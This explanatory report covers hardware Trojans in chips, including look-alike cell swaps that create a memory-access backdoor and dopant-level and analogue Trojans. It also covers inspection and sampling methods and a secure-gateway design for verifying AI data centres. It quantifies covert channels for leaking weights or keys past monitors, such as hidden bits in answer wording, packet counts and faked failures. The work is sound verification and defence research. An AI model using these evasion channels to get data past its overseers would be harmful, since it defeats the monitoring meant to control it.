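Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send a foundry a layout file that gives the position and shape of every transistor and wire. NIST, the US standards institute, lists Trojan insertion (the addition of hidden malicious circuits) among the risks of relying on outside foundries.

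A layout consists mostly of *standard cells*, ready-made blocks of transistors that each do one small job. An inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged. A typical library of these cells contains hundreds of types. Filler cells, which perform no logic, occupy the gaps between the others.

An attacker could turn a clean layout into a chip with a hidden function in several ways:

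- put working logic where the layout has filler cells
- swap one logic cell for another
- reroute some of the wires
- change how a transistor behaves without changing its shape
- deliver a different chip in the same package

Swapping cells doesn't require the whole foundry to cooperate. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) points out that one employee with access to the files could do it, and so could an outsider who intercepts the files on their way to the foundry. The foundry would then make chips from the altered files in its normal production.

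The designer could also publish one layout and send the foundry another. Comparing the silicon with the published layout would expose this too. But if the published layout contains a Trojan, the chip will match it, so the operator still needs the design review.

It is unknown how often anyone has hidden a malicious circuit in a chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, said that no malicious implant had been publicly documented, but that research had shown one to be "very possible".

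### Comparing four chips with their layouts

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) measured how well inspectors can find altered cells in four chips. The chips came from successive manufacturing generations, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres after the approximate size of their smallest features.

Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the team had the original layouts. Nobody could add a Trojan to chips that already existed, so a red team altered the layout files instead, changing ten cells in each. Four of the changes made it look as if the chip had extra logic cells, and six as if it had the wrong ones. A blue team then searched for the differences without knowing where they were. It worked as follows:

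1. A milling machine removes most of the silicon from the back of the chip, and a chemical dissolves the rest. This exposes the lowest layer, which contains the cells.
2. A scanning electron microscope photographs the layer in several thousand pieces, and software joins the pictures together.
3. The software lines up the combined picture with the layout, corrects small distortions and cuts out each cell.
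4. Where the layout has a filler cell, the software looks for *vias*, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. If it finds any, the chip probably has a logic cell there.
5. Where the layout has a logic cell, the software compares the picture with a reference picture of that cell type and flags any cell that looks different.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
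| Area photographed (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to look at each one. Dirt caused some of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

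The three missed changes matter more, because all three were replaced cells on the chip with the smallest features. AI chips have much smaller features than that chip and are far larger. An H100 is about 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the speed of the 28 nm test would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph it. A separate meter chip of 10 square millimetres would take about 16 days. Microscopes designed for chips could be faster, but finer features need more detailed pictures.

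The pictures also show only the lowest layer. An attacker could reroute wires in the layers above without changing how the cells look.

### Cells with opposite logic that look the same

Puschner and colleagues thought a better microscope and better software might find the changes that had been missed. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures to find out whether the pictures or the cells themselves had caused the misses.

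The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but did different jobs. The similarity score is the share of vias that line up, so a score of 1 means the two patterns are identical. If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of them line up, the score is 12/16 = 0.75.

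The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original study had missed.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms, new method | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Average similarity score | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
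| Pairs with identical vias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The 65 nm images contain bright flaws that the software misidentified as vias, which explains the thousands of false alarms. The older method handles such flaws better, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

This success is weak evidence of how inspection would fare against a skilled attacker, because the red team in 2023 picked its replacement cells at random. An attacker who knew the library would pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found such pairs in all four libraries, and in most pairs the two cells do opposite jobs. At 28 nm, four of the five identical-looking pairs consist of an inverter and a buffer. The fifth consists of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs *invisible inversions*.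 When they tested swaps within the five pairs, even their own method missed a large share.

A sharper image would not help if the vias really are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the libraries and expect it to get worse as features shrink.

### A backdoor made from two swapped cells

To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, the small open-source processor on which Dai and colleagues had tested their proofs. Ibex has a circuit that controls whether the running program may use protected memory. In the 28 nm version, replacing two cells with their opposites made this circuit always allow access. The 65 nm version required three replacements. The new cells connect to the wires in the same places as the originals, so the attacker would not have to reroute anything.

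Dorschel and colleagues did not manufacture the altered processor, but they built their designs from the same libraries as the photographed chips, so the existing pictures already showed what nearly all the cells would look like. On that evidence, an inspector using the 2023 method would not see the change.

If a guarantee processor had this backdoor, any program running on it could read the processor's signing key and any data it had stored about the operator's work. A proof that the design keeps programs apart would still be correct, but the chip would no longer match the design. This backdoor is easy to find by testing, because a program without permission only has to try to read protected memory. A backdoor that stayed inactive until it received a secret trigger would be much harder to find, but would need many more swapped cells.

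### Leaving look-alike cells out of the design

This problem is easy to remedy. Before the design tools choose cells for a circuit, the designer forbids them to use either of two cells that look identical. An attacker can still put a forbidden cell on the chip, but it will not look like any cell that belongs there, so an inspector can notice it.

For the 28 nm version of Ibex, Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types, each with eight variants. This increased the chip's area by 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its delays by 0.047%. A designer has to analyse each library only once, and can do so without a microscope if the foundry provides the via positions. Dorschel and colleagues want foundries to ensure that no two cell types in a new library have the same pattern.

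An operator could make this a condition of accepting governance hardware, but would have to do so before manufacture, because nothing can be done about look-alike cells in existing chips.

Designers can also make it harder to add cells, for example by leaving less empty space on the chip. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, totaling 23 chip designers, strengthened layouts against a red team of three experts.

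Dorschel and colleagues state several limits to their results. They studied only four libraries, only one of them at 28 nm. The cells they call indistinguishable look the same in these pictures, but other kinds of microscopy might tell them apart. They did not check whether electrical tests would reveal the swaps. They also assumed that the original design was honest and that the attacker could only swap cells from the same library.

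### Changes below the level of cells

A dishonest foundry could also tamper with a chip's doping instead of swapping cells. Doping is the addition of small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. A *dopant-level Trojan* changes the doping of some transistors to alter their behavior, for instance so that they always give the same output. The transistors' shapes and wiring stay the same, so ordinary pictures don't reveal the change. Some electron microscope techniques can show doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that using them on a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

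An *analogue Trojan* responds to a physical quantity, such as a gradual build-up of electric charge, rather than to a particular digital input. Semiconductor Engineering describes one from the University of Michigan that can be as small as a single gate. Matthew Hicks, one of its designers, said that his laboratory had since built Trojans that depend on each machine's electrical peculiarities. A trigger that works on one machine then fails on another that contains the same Trojan, so a tester who tries a known trigger on a spare machine may wrongly conclude that there is no Trojan.

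### What opening a sample can show

The electron microscope method destroys the chip, so an operator can inspect only a sample. If a share f of all chips has been altered and the operator opens n chips picked at random, the probability of opening at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, chance of including at least one of them. But if only one chip in a batch of 100,000 is altered, the chance that the sample includes it is 300/100,000, or 0.3%.

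| Altered chips among 100,000 | Chance of finding one by opening 300 | Chips to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

A foundry prints a chip's circuits through masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. A change to a mask appears in every chip made with it, so inspectors need to open only a handful of chips if their microscope can show the change. To alter only a few chips, an attacker has to either make a second set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for an advanced process, or slip altered chips into the shipment later, and a state could do either.

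Sampling therefore protects weights much better than keys. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips each leaked a different part of a terabyte of weights at 1 bit per second. The theft would take about 250 years, and opening 300 chips would probably expose it. A single altered chip could leak a 256-bit key in about four minutes, and opening 300 chips would almost certainly miss it.

The formula also assumes that the microscope reveals every altered chip. If it had only a 50% chance of revealing each one, independently of the others, the 95% would fall to 78%. If the alteration is an invisible inversion, the operator won't find it no matter how many chips they open.

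The operator can't run a chip after inspecting it this way. If all 300 sampled chips are clean, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1,000 of the remaining 99,700 are altered, but it can't be sure that any particular one is clean. This conclusion holds only if the operator chooses the sample at random, after the supplier's last chance to touch the shipment. A supplier that could predict the choice would make sure that those 300 chips were clean. Replacement chips that arrive later need their own sample.

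Small governance chips are also much faster to inspect. At the speed of the 28 nm test, 300 meter chips of 10 square millimetres would take about 13 years of microscope time, or about six months with 25 microscopes. Inspecting 300 chips the size of an H100 would take more than 1,000 years of microscope time. The verifier may also object to the inspection, since an operator that takes apart 300 governance chips could learn how to tamper with the rest.

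### Imaging chips without destroying them

An operator would learn more from a method that could examine the chips it will use. X-rays can show a chip's structure in three dimensions, but Dorschel and colleagues note that this has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

Infrared imaging is much cheaper. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can see into a chip through its back. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, did this with a light source of about 1,050 nanometres and a slightly modified digital camera. According to Bunnie Studios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, a post on Huang's blog, the aim is to check chips already in finished products, ideally with equipment ordinary users can afford.

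Ordinary optics can't show details much smaller than half the wavelength of the light, here about 500 nanometres, so they can show the size and position of larger blocks in a modern chip but not single transistors. Huang combines the pictures with self-tests, in which the chip checks its own small-scale circuits. A malicious chip might contain extra circuits that fake the test results, but those circuits would take up space, and the pictures can rule out blocks large enough to contain them.

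The same approach can show the maximum amount of data a chip could store. Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) reports that infrared images of a 22 nm chip can't distinguish individual memory cells but can still put an upper limit on the number of bits in a block of memory. A computer can overwrite or check all its known memory during a secure startup, but a designer might have hidden some. A compute meter should store little more than a total and a key, and knowing its maximum memory would also show how much stolen data it could collect before sending it out.

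Infrared pictures would not reveal the two swapped cells in Ibex or a change in doping. The back of an AI chip also usually faces its cooler, so a technician would have to remove the cooler to photograph it. If the chip is in an enclosure that wipes its secrets when opened, both sides would have to take the pictures together before sealing the enclosure.

### Power and electrical fingerprints

Extra circuits use power and slow down neighbouring signals, so inspectors can also look for a Trojan by measuring a chip while it runs. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such methods require access to the design and a chip known to be clean for comparison. Buyers of ready-made processors usually have neither.

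Hallman describes comparing chips from the same batch as a way to catch counterfeits. This doesn't require a clean reference. It can reveal a few odd chips among many normal ones, but it would miss a change to the mask that affected the whole batch, because all the chips would match.

The operator could get the missing reference by measuring some chips and then opening them for inspection under the microscope. It would compare the chips still in use with the measurements from the opened chips that proved clean. However, even chips without a Trojan differ slightly in power use and speed, and those differences can easily hide a Trojan of a few cells among millions.

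A Trojan is easier to measure while it is active, so testers try to trigger it. Hasan and colleagues took a processor with a published design and looked for internal events that rarely happen, since an attacker would probably choose one of these as a trigger. An AI model then wrote programs to cause them. On two other processors, whose designs the researchers treated as unknown, the programs triggered more than 80% of the rarest events. This method is useful for finding carelessly designed Trojans, but it leaves up to a fifth of those events untested and won't find a trigger that depends on one particular 128-bit number.

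### Chips that the operator configures

Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs, which are grids of blocks that the user configures after manufacture, for guarantee processors. They note that the same logic can be configured in many different ways, which makes many Trojans impractical. For example, if a Trojan copies the signal from one fixed position on the grid, and the key is equally likely to pass through any of 1,000 positions, the Trojan would have a 0.1% chance of copying the key.

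The supplier must not control the choice of configuration. The verifier might not trust a choice the operator made alone, so the two could choose at random together, using the same kind of coin flip they can use for signatures.

Some parts of an FPGA are not configurable, such as the circuits that load the configuration and those that connect the chip to the outside. An attacker would concentrate on these parts, so inspectors should too. FPGAs are also slower and more expensive than fixed chips that do the same job. Precursor, a handheld security device, uses an FPGA, and Bunnie Studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* gives that chip's cost as a reason to develop infrared inspection, which might make a cheaper fixed chip trustworthy enough to use instead.

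### Processors from several suppliers

Voting among guarantee processors from three suppliers protects the verdict better than it protects the secrets. Petrie and Aarne compare this voting to the duplicate processors that safety-critical machines use to detect faults.

Suppose each supplier's processor has a 5% chance of being malicious, independently of the others. With one processor, the chance of a false verdict is 5%. With three, a false verdict needs at least two malicious processors, and the probability of that is

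3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

But the chance that at least one malicious processor has access to the secrets rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

A voting circuit that passes on only the majority's answer works only if honest processors produce identical output, so they can't each add random numbers or their own signature. The voting circuit could sign the agreed answer itself, but it would then become the part both sides most need to inspect.

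If the voting rule required all three processors to agree, one malicious processor could block any report and use the gaps to send a message. Petrie and Aarne warn that adding suppliers may make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the use of the AI chip.

The calculation assumes that the suppliers are independent, but they may not be. Three companies might use the same foundry, cell library or design software, and an attacker at the shared supplier could compromise all of their processors. Independence is easier to get with older manufacturing processes, because many more factories offer them.

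### Stronger checks for the most critical chips

Each of these methods misses something important. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats and countermeasures from design to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. It also suggests that neutral third parties carry out the verification and that companies share manufacturing data in ways that protect trade secrets. A neutral laboratory could compare chips with a confidential layout and open samples without showing the operator how to tamper with the chips.

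The US government already grades its chips in a similar way. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* sets three levels of assurance for custom chips and FPGAs in defence systems, based on how much harm their failure or subversion could do to the country. The agency's catalogue of threats has 18 categories, including design software and circuits bought from other companies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

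Dorschel and colleagues suggest an order for adding checks within a limited budget:

1. Protect the layout files and record who changes them.
2. Exclude look-alike cells from the design.
3. Run electrical and functional tests on the finished chips.
4. Compare samples with the layout under an electron microscope.
5. Use microscopy that reveals doping, if the required assurance justifies the cost.

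For AI governance, the highest level should cover the gateway that sends reports out of the building and any circuit that signs them. These parts can be small and slow, so their makers can use an old process with large features, leave out look-alike cells and supply enough spares for inspectors to open. Inspectors could also photograph each part in infrared before it is used. A guarantee processor that has to keep up with an AI chip needs a more modern process, and the operator would have to accept weaker evidence about it. The AI chip itself has 80 billion transistors or more, too many to inspect fully, so the operator has to rely mainly on shielding and the gateway to stop a hidden circuit from sending anything out.

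## Making each side's devices check the other's

Inspectors who open 300 chips out of 100,000 will almost certainly miss a single altered one. The operator need not rely on such inspections if it treats the verifier's device as malicious and controls everything the device sends. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices could hide functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest simple, open designs that all parties have vetted, physical scans of the finished devices, and physical limits on what the devices can send. The limits would still protect the operator if the design review and scans missed something.

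Cankaya and colleagues base a complete design on this idea. Their *secure gateway* sits on the links between an AI data centre and the outside world, and sends hashes of all the data crossing those links to the verifier. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and the operator supplies the equipment that checks and forwards them. Each side trusts only its own processors and uses them to check the other's.

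### One packet's path through the gateway

Suppose a language model is answering a customer. The answer leaves the data centre in packets, which are small blocks of data. Each packet has a header with delivery information, such as addresses and sequence numbers, and a payload with the content. In the simplest case, the payload is one token of the answer wrapped in about 200 bytes of standard text. Before the data centre encrypts the packet for the internet, the packet goes through the gateway:

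1. The gateway overwrites the header fields that the sender could have chosen freely.
2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
3. The verifier's processor computes a hash of the payload, or of a group of payloads.
4. The processor sends the hash, and nothing else, towards the verifier along a separate optical fibre.
5. A splitter on this fibre gives the operator a copy of the light. The operator computes the hash from its own copy of the data and compares the two.
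6. A re-timing stage that the operator owns receives the hash and sends it on at a fixed time.
7. A second splitter, after the re-timing stage, returns a copy to the verifier's processor, which checks that the operator has not changed the hash.

The headers need cleaning because network standards leave many choices open. For example, a computer that opens a connection typically picks one of 28,232 port numbers, and its choice can carry almost 15 hidden bits. The gateway fills such fields with random numbers from a coin flip between the two sides, and keeps a table so that it can translate the replies. Fixed values wouldn't be safe for every field, because an attacker who can predict a connection's sequence numbers can take the connection over. Cankaya and colleagues included this cleaning to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of undeclared work, but it works just as well against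 a malicious network card that hides the operator's secrets in the same fields.

A payload has only one correct hash, so the operator can predict every bit that the verifier's processor should send. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a wider system in which the processor also signs its hashes. The signature scheme would then have to allow only one valid signature per hash, or the signatures could carry hidden data. Cankaya keeps timestamps out of the stream because their last digits could carry data too, so each side records for itself when each hash arrives.

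The operator should finish its comparison before a hash leaves the building. A typical hash has 256 bits, so one false hash could carry a whole encryption key. Because the operator owns the re-timing stage, it can hold each hash there until its own result matches.

A malicious processor could then signal only by deliberately producing wrong hashes, which the operator would block. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit and proposes that the parties agree on a maximum rate. But the timing of a fault also carries information, as it does with missing reports. At one hash per second over a year, the timing of each fault could carry about 25 bits, so a dozen faults could leak a 256-bit key. Releasing the hashes in hourly batches, and withholding the whole batch after a mismatch, reduces the leak to 13 bits per fault.

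### Splitters, new light and one-way links

Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are much simpler than any processor. Manufacturers make the simplest kind by fusing the glass cores of two fibres so that light passes from one into the other. This kind contains no circuits, and either side can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests that technicians should be able to swap splitters while the system runs, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory at short notice. Copper cables don't allow a splitter without circuits, because a device that copies their signal has to read it electronically.

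A splitter copies all the light, but the operator's ordinary receiver records only 0s and 1s. A malicious transmitter could therefore hide information in the light's wavelength, polarisation or phase, and a special receiver at the verifier's end could read it. *Optical-electrical-optical conversion* removes these variations. The operator's receiver turns the light into electrical 0s and 1s, and the operator's own laser produces new light from those digits alone. The operator also decides when its laser sends, which removes hidden timing signals.

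*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the American research institute MIRI, proposes the same conversion for fibres that leave a group of server racks. In that proposal the verifier controls the equipment, because the aim is to stop the operator from smuggling data. A handful of converters would be enough for racks that only run finished models, but each group of racks used for training might need hundreds, at a few percent of the cost of the servers. An operator who wants to clean only the link that carries hashes needs very few.

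The verifier also has to send messages in, such as requests for the hashes it wants to examine. A *data diode* is a link that carries data in only one direction. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, can serve as a diode, but it may block only certain wavelengths. Cankaya would therefore also leave the laser out of the receiving end and the light detector out of the sending end. With splitters on both sides of the diode, the operator can see whether any light travels backwards.

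If the fibre that carries the hashes is also one-way, the verifier can't use it to send the hash processor a secret trigger. But the processor reads all the traffic that enters the data centre, so a spy posing as a customer could put a trigger in a question. The operator can't filter out a trigger without knowing what it looks like, so it relies on the comparison and the re-timing stage to stop any message that a triggered processor tries to send.

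### Examining the data inside the operator's building

The hashes commit the operator to its records, so it can't change them later, but they don't show whether it followed the rules. To check that, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data. In Cankaya's system, the data go into an *auditing environment*, a small isolated cluster inside the operator's own data centre. It contains at least three groups of processors from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

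1. The verifier sends in the chosen hashes over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching data, a description of them, and the technical records needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each group of processors receives the same inputs and checks the data against the hashes.
4. Each group repeats the AI computation and compares the result with the original output.
5. Each group checks the work against the agreed rules, for instance whether the model is on a list of approved models.
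6. The groups compare their verdicts. If they disagree, no verdict leaves.
7. The agreed result leaves through splitters and the operator's re-timing stage, so both sides see the same message.

If the groups find no violation, the message can be just the list of chosen hashes, which the verifier already has. If they find one, the message can point to the hashes of the suspicious data. A malicious processor can't add anything to the message, because the operator's own processors must produce an identical one.

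Repeating AI work in a reasonable time requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to vet. Cankaya pairs these chips with a small, simple processor. The processor gives the chips the inputs but withholds the output that the operator claims, then compares the chips' results with that output itself. Without the claimed output, a malicious chip can't fake a match. This can also protect the operator, because the chips' results go to the processor, which needs to report only whether they match.

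Cankaya sets a much stricter standard for leaks from the auditing environment than from the rest of the data centre. The environment contains programmable devices that the verifier controls and that work directly with model weights, customer data and training data, so even a few leaked bits could matter. But it might fill only three racks, so it is practical to guard it strictly. The parties could also wipe its memory between audits by filling it with random data and then asking for random samples to confirm that the data are there, which would bring the environment closer to Lampson's ideal of a program without memory. Cankaya expects wiping to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of racks and hours for its drives.

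Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests doing these checks in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The operator would then have to send its secrets there, whereas in Cankaya's system they never leave the building, even encrypted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the mechanisms that would need early work. An auditing environment on the operator's site avoids moving the secrets but not the other difficulties, because the verifier has to install its own processors in a building the operator controls and make sure nobody tampers with them.

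### Guessing the data behind a hash

Although a hash can't be reversed to recover the original data, anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches. If each hash covers a single token in a standard wrapper, and the model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, the verifier needs only a table of 200,000 hashes to read every answer.

Covering more tokens with each hash makes the tokens harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second, about the speed of specialised Bitcoin-mining hardware. The chip can try 5.2 × 10^20 guesses in a month. With 200,000 possible tokens at each position, that is enough to find any sequence of up to 3.9 tokens (200,000^3.9 ≈ 5 × 10^20). Real text is more predictable. If only about 1,000 tokens are likely at each position, the attacker can find sequences of nearly seven. Cankaya and colleagues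 therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or computing each hash over many packets, such as 100. At 1,000 likely tokens per position, the same chip would take about 160 million years to try all sequences of ten.

Longer groups don't help if the verifier already has a full copy of what it suspects was sent. For instance, it could hash a published document and learn whether the data centre had sent it to somebody. A *salt*, which is a random number hashed together with the data, prevents this because a correct guess of the data is no longer enough to reproduce the hash. Cankaya and colleagues note that unpredictable entries in the data, such as the exact time of an answer, have the same effect.

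The salt solves the problem only if the verifier doesn't know it, unlike password salts, which websites can store openly because they only have to make prepared tables useless. It also has to be too long to guess (128 bits would do) and different for each hash, so that revealing one in an audit doesn't expose the rest. The operator should choose the salt, because if the verifier's processor chose it, the processor could try salts until the hash contained the bits it was meant to leak. The verifier can still rely on the hash, because the operator can't find different data and a different salt that give the same hash.

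Salts do not hide how many hashes there are. If each hash covers 100 packets, the number of hashes per hour shows how busy the data centre is. To hide this, an operator would have to send hashes at a constant rate and fill the gaps with hashes of dummy data, and the audit rules would have to allow the dummy hashes.

### What the leak estimates measure

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could still get through the gateway in three ways. They assume a dishonest operator controls the whole data centre and wants to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

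The first way is to vary the number of packets. A link that carries 100 billion bits per second can send about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in 10 milliseconds. If the gateway releases packets in 10-millisecond windows, the operator can choose how many to put in each. That choice carries log₂(625,000), or about 19, bits per window, which is about 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. The gateway can prevent both by fixing the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections. Then only the opening and closing of connections can carry a signal.

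Faking hardware failures is a slower way to leak data. At the rate that Cankaya and colleagues take from Meta's records, a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If each failure interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point where the answer breaks off can carry log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits, for a total of roughly 1,000 bits a day.

The wording of the model's answers can carry the most hidden data. A checker that repeats the computation has to tolerate small differences, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At full capacity, 200,000 chips would produce 400 million tokens per second and could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days.

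| Way of hiding data | Estimate for a dishonest operator | Verifier's hash processor | Hidden circuit in an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | 19 bits per 10 ms, before the gateway fixes number and order | None, if the operator fixes the number and order of hashes | Possible until the gateway fixes number and order |
| Faked failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Only wrong or missing hashes, within a budget | 13 bits per interrupted answer |
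| Words of the answers | About 0.1 bits per token | None, if it receives only a copy of the traffic | About 0.1 bits per token |

The totals therefore do not apply to a spying device, although some of the methods do. The hash processor cannot influence the answers if it receives only a copy of the traffic. A hidden circuit in an AI chip can, but the person receiving the secrets would probably see only the answers to their own questions, not the output of 200,000 chips. Those answers could still be enough to leak a 256-bit key. It would take 20 interrupted answers at 13 bits each, or about 2,600 tokens of ordinary text (a few pages) at 0.1 bits per token. The estimate of 0.1 bits assumes that somebody checks the answers by repeating the computation. Without such checks, the circuit would have much more freedom to alter the answers.

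### Spot checks and adversaries who fear discovery

The verifier can check a random sample of hashes instead of every record, using the same formula as for opening a random sample of chips. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the hashes belong to misreported work, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre. If each hash covers 100 packets of 200 bytes, 3,200 checks expose about 64 megabytes of answers, whereas they estimate that 100,000 chips could send up to 1,260 million gigabytes a year. Sampling limits how much customer data enters the auditing environment, but it does not limit the exposure of the weights, because the processors need the whole model to repeat even one answer.

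The operator, by contrast, has to check every hash the processor sends. If one in a million hashes were false, 3,200 random checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a false one.

The verifier can rely on samples to deter what the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call a *covert adversary*, one that will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. Deterrence works when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the gain from cheating. If a state would lose 100 times what it could gain, a detection rate just above 1% is enough. Cankaya argues that this reverses the usual difficulty of computer security, in which a defender has to stop every attack, because a covert adversary has to avoid discovery every time.

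MIRI uses this argument to justify accepting a few thousand hidden bits per second from a monitored data centre. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take about a twentieth of a second. The argument therefore suits the verifier, which mainly wants to prevent large undeclared projects, better than the operator. A verifier that values the agreement may be afraid to spy, but if it spies anyway, catching it does not make the stolen secret safe again. Cankaya also points out that a state can test an attack in private on a copy of the equipment and use it only once it works reliably. An operator should therefore use deterrence only in addition to strict limits on what can leave.

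### The debate over trusted silicon

Cankaya recommends that researchers put much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. Three decades of work on warhead barriers have not produced one, and dopant-level Trojans remain hard to detect. Even a trusted main processor would not be enough, because the receiver that turns light into bits contains its own complex signal processor. A gateway also works with AI chips already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

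*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that monitoring a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, while monitoring the much faster links between its AI chips would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, even with random sampling.

The argument for functions inside the chip is that they can observe the work directly, while outside devices have to infer it. A gateway at the edge of the data centre, for example, can't see work whose results stay inside. Baker and colleagues think on-chip functions could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Scher and Thiergart consider a compromise, in which a guarantee processor compares each chip's memory with the declared work. They estimate that one version could be ready for testing in less than two years and then fit existing chips, but both sides would have to trust it.

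Harack is more optimistic about existing hardware, and considers trusted execution environments "probably enough to get us started" for work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated how several organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on their private data. But Harack would not rely on this technology against a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. The two positions are compatible, because a company and its regulator could start with protected processors today, while rival states would have good reason to prefer a system designed on the assumption that the other side's processors are malicious.

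Even with the gateway, each side still needs some processors that it trusts, and Cankaya would count only chips made and assembled in that side's own country. Few countries can make advanced chips, but the operator's re-timing stage could run on old and simple electronics. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a data centre with 100,000 chips sends 200 million packets per second. If each hash covered a million packets, the re-timing stage would have to handle only 200 hashes, or about 51,000 bits, per second, though each audit would then have to repeat more work. The operator would also have to recompute the hashes from 40 gigabytes of traffic per second, which takes faster hardware. It could buy this hardware from several suppliers and release a hash only if all the machines produced the same one, so that a single uncompromised machine would be enough to stop a false hash.

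### What could make the gateway fail

The gateway controls only the links that pass through it, so the rest of the site has to be sealed. MIRI surveyed the physical ways data could bypass monitored fibres, including radio waves, power lines, sound and cooling water. It estimates that enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. These figures come from a three-week study that did not build a prototype. They also leave out the cost of guards and inspections, and an inspection that takes apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

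Guards, inspectors and sensors from the verifier's side also create new opportunities for spying. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another, and sensors that can send the verifier only an alarm. But a sensor could be rigged to leak information through its alarms, so the operator would have to count alarms in the same budget as faults.

Exact recomputation is another burden. AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. A chip that kept only three significant figures would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip handles together. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems for running models already give identical results if all these conditions stay the same, and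 that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software whose results don't depend on how requests are grouped. The operator would still have to record the conditions and keep old software for as long as the verifier could ask about it. Such records can reveal engineering secrets, so they should go only to the auditing environment.

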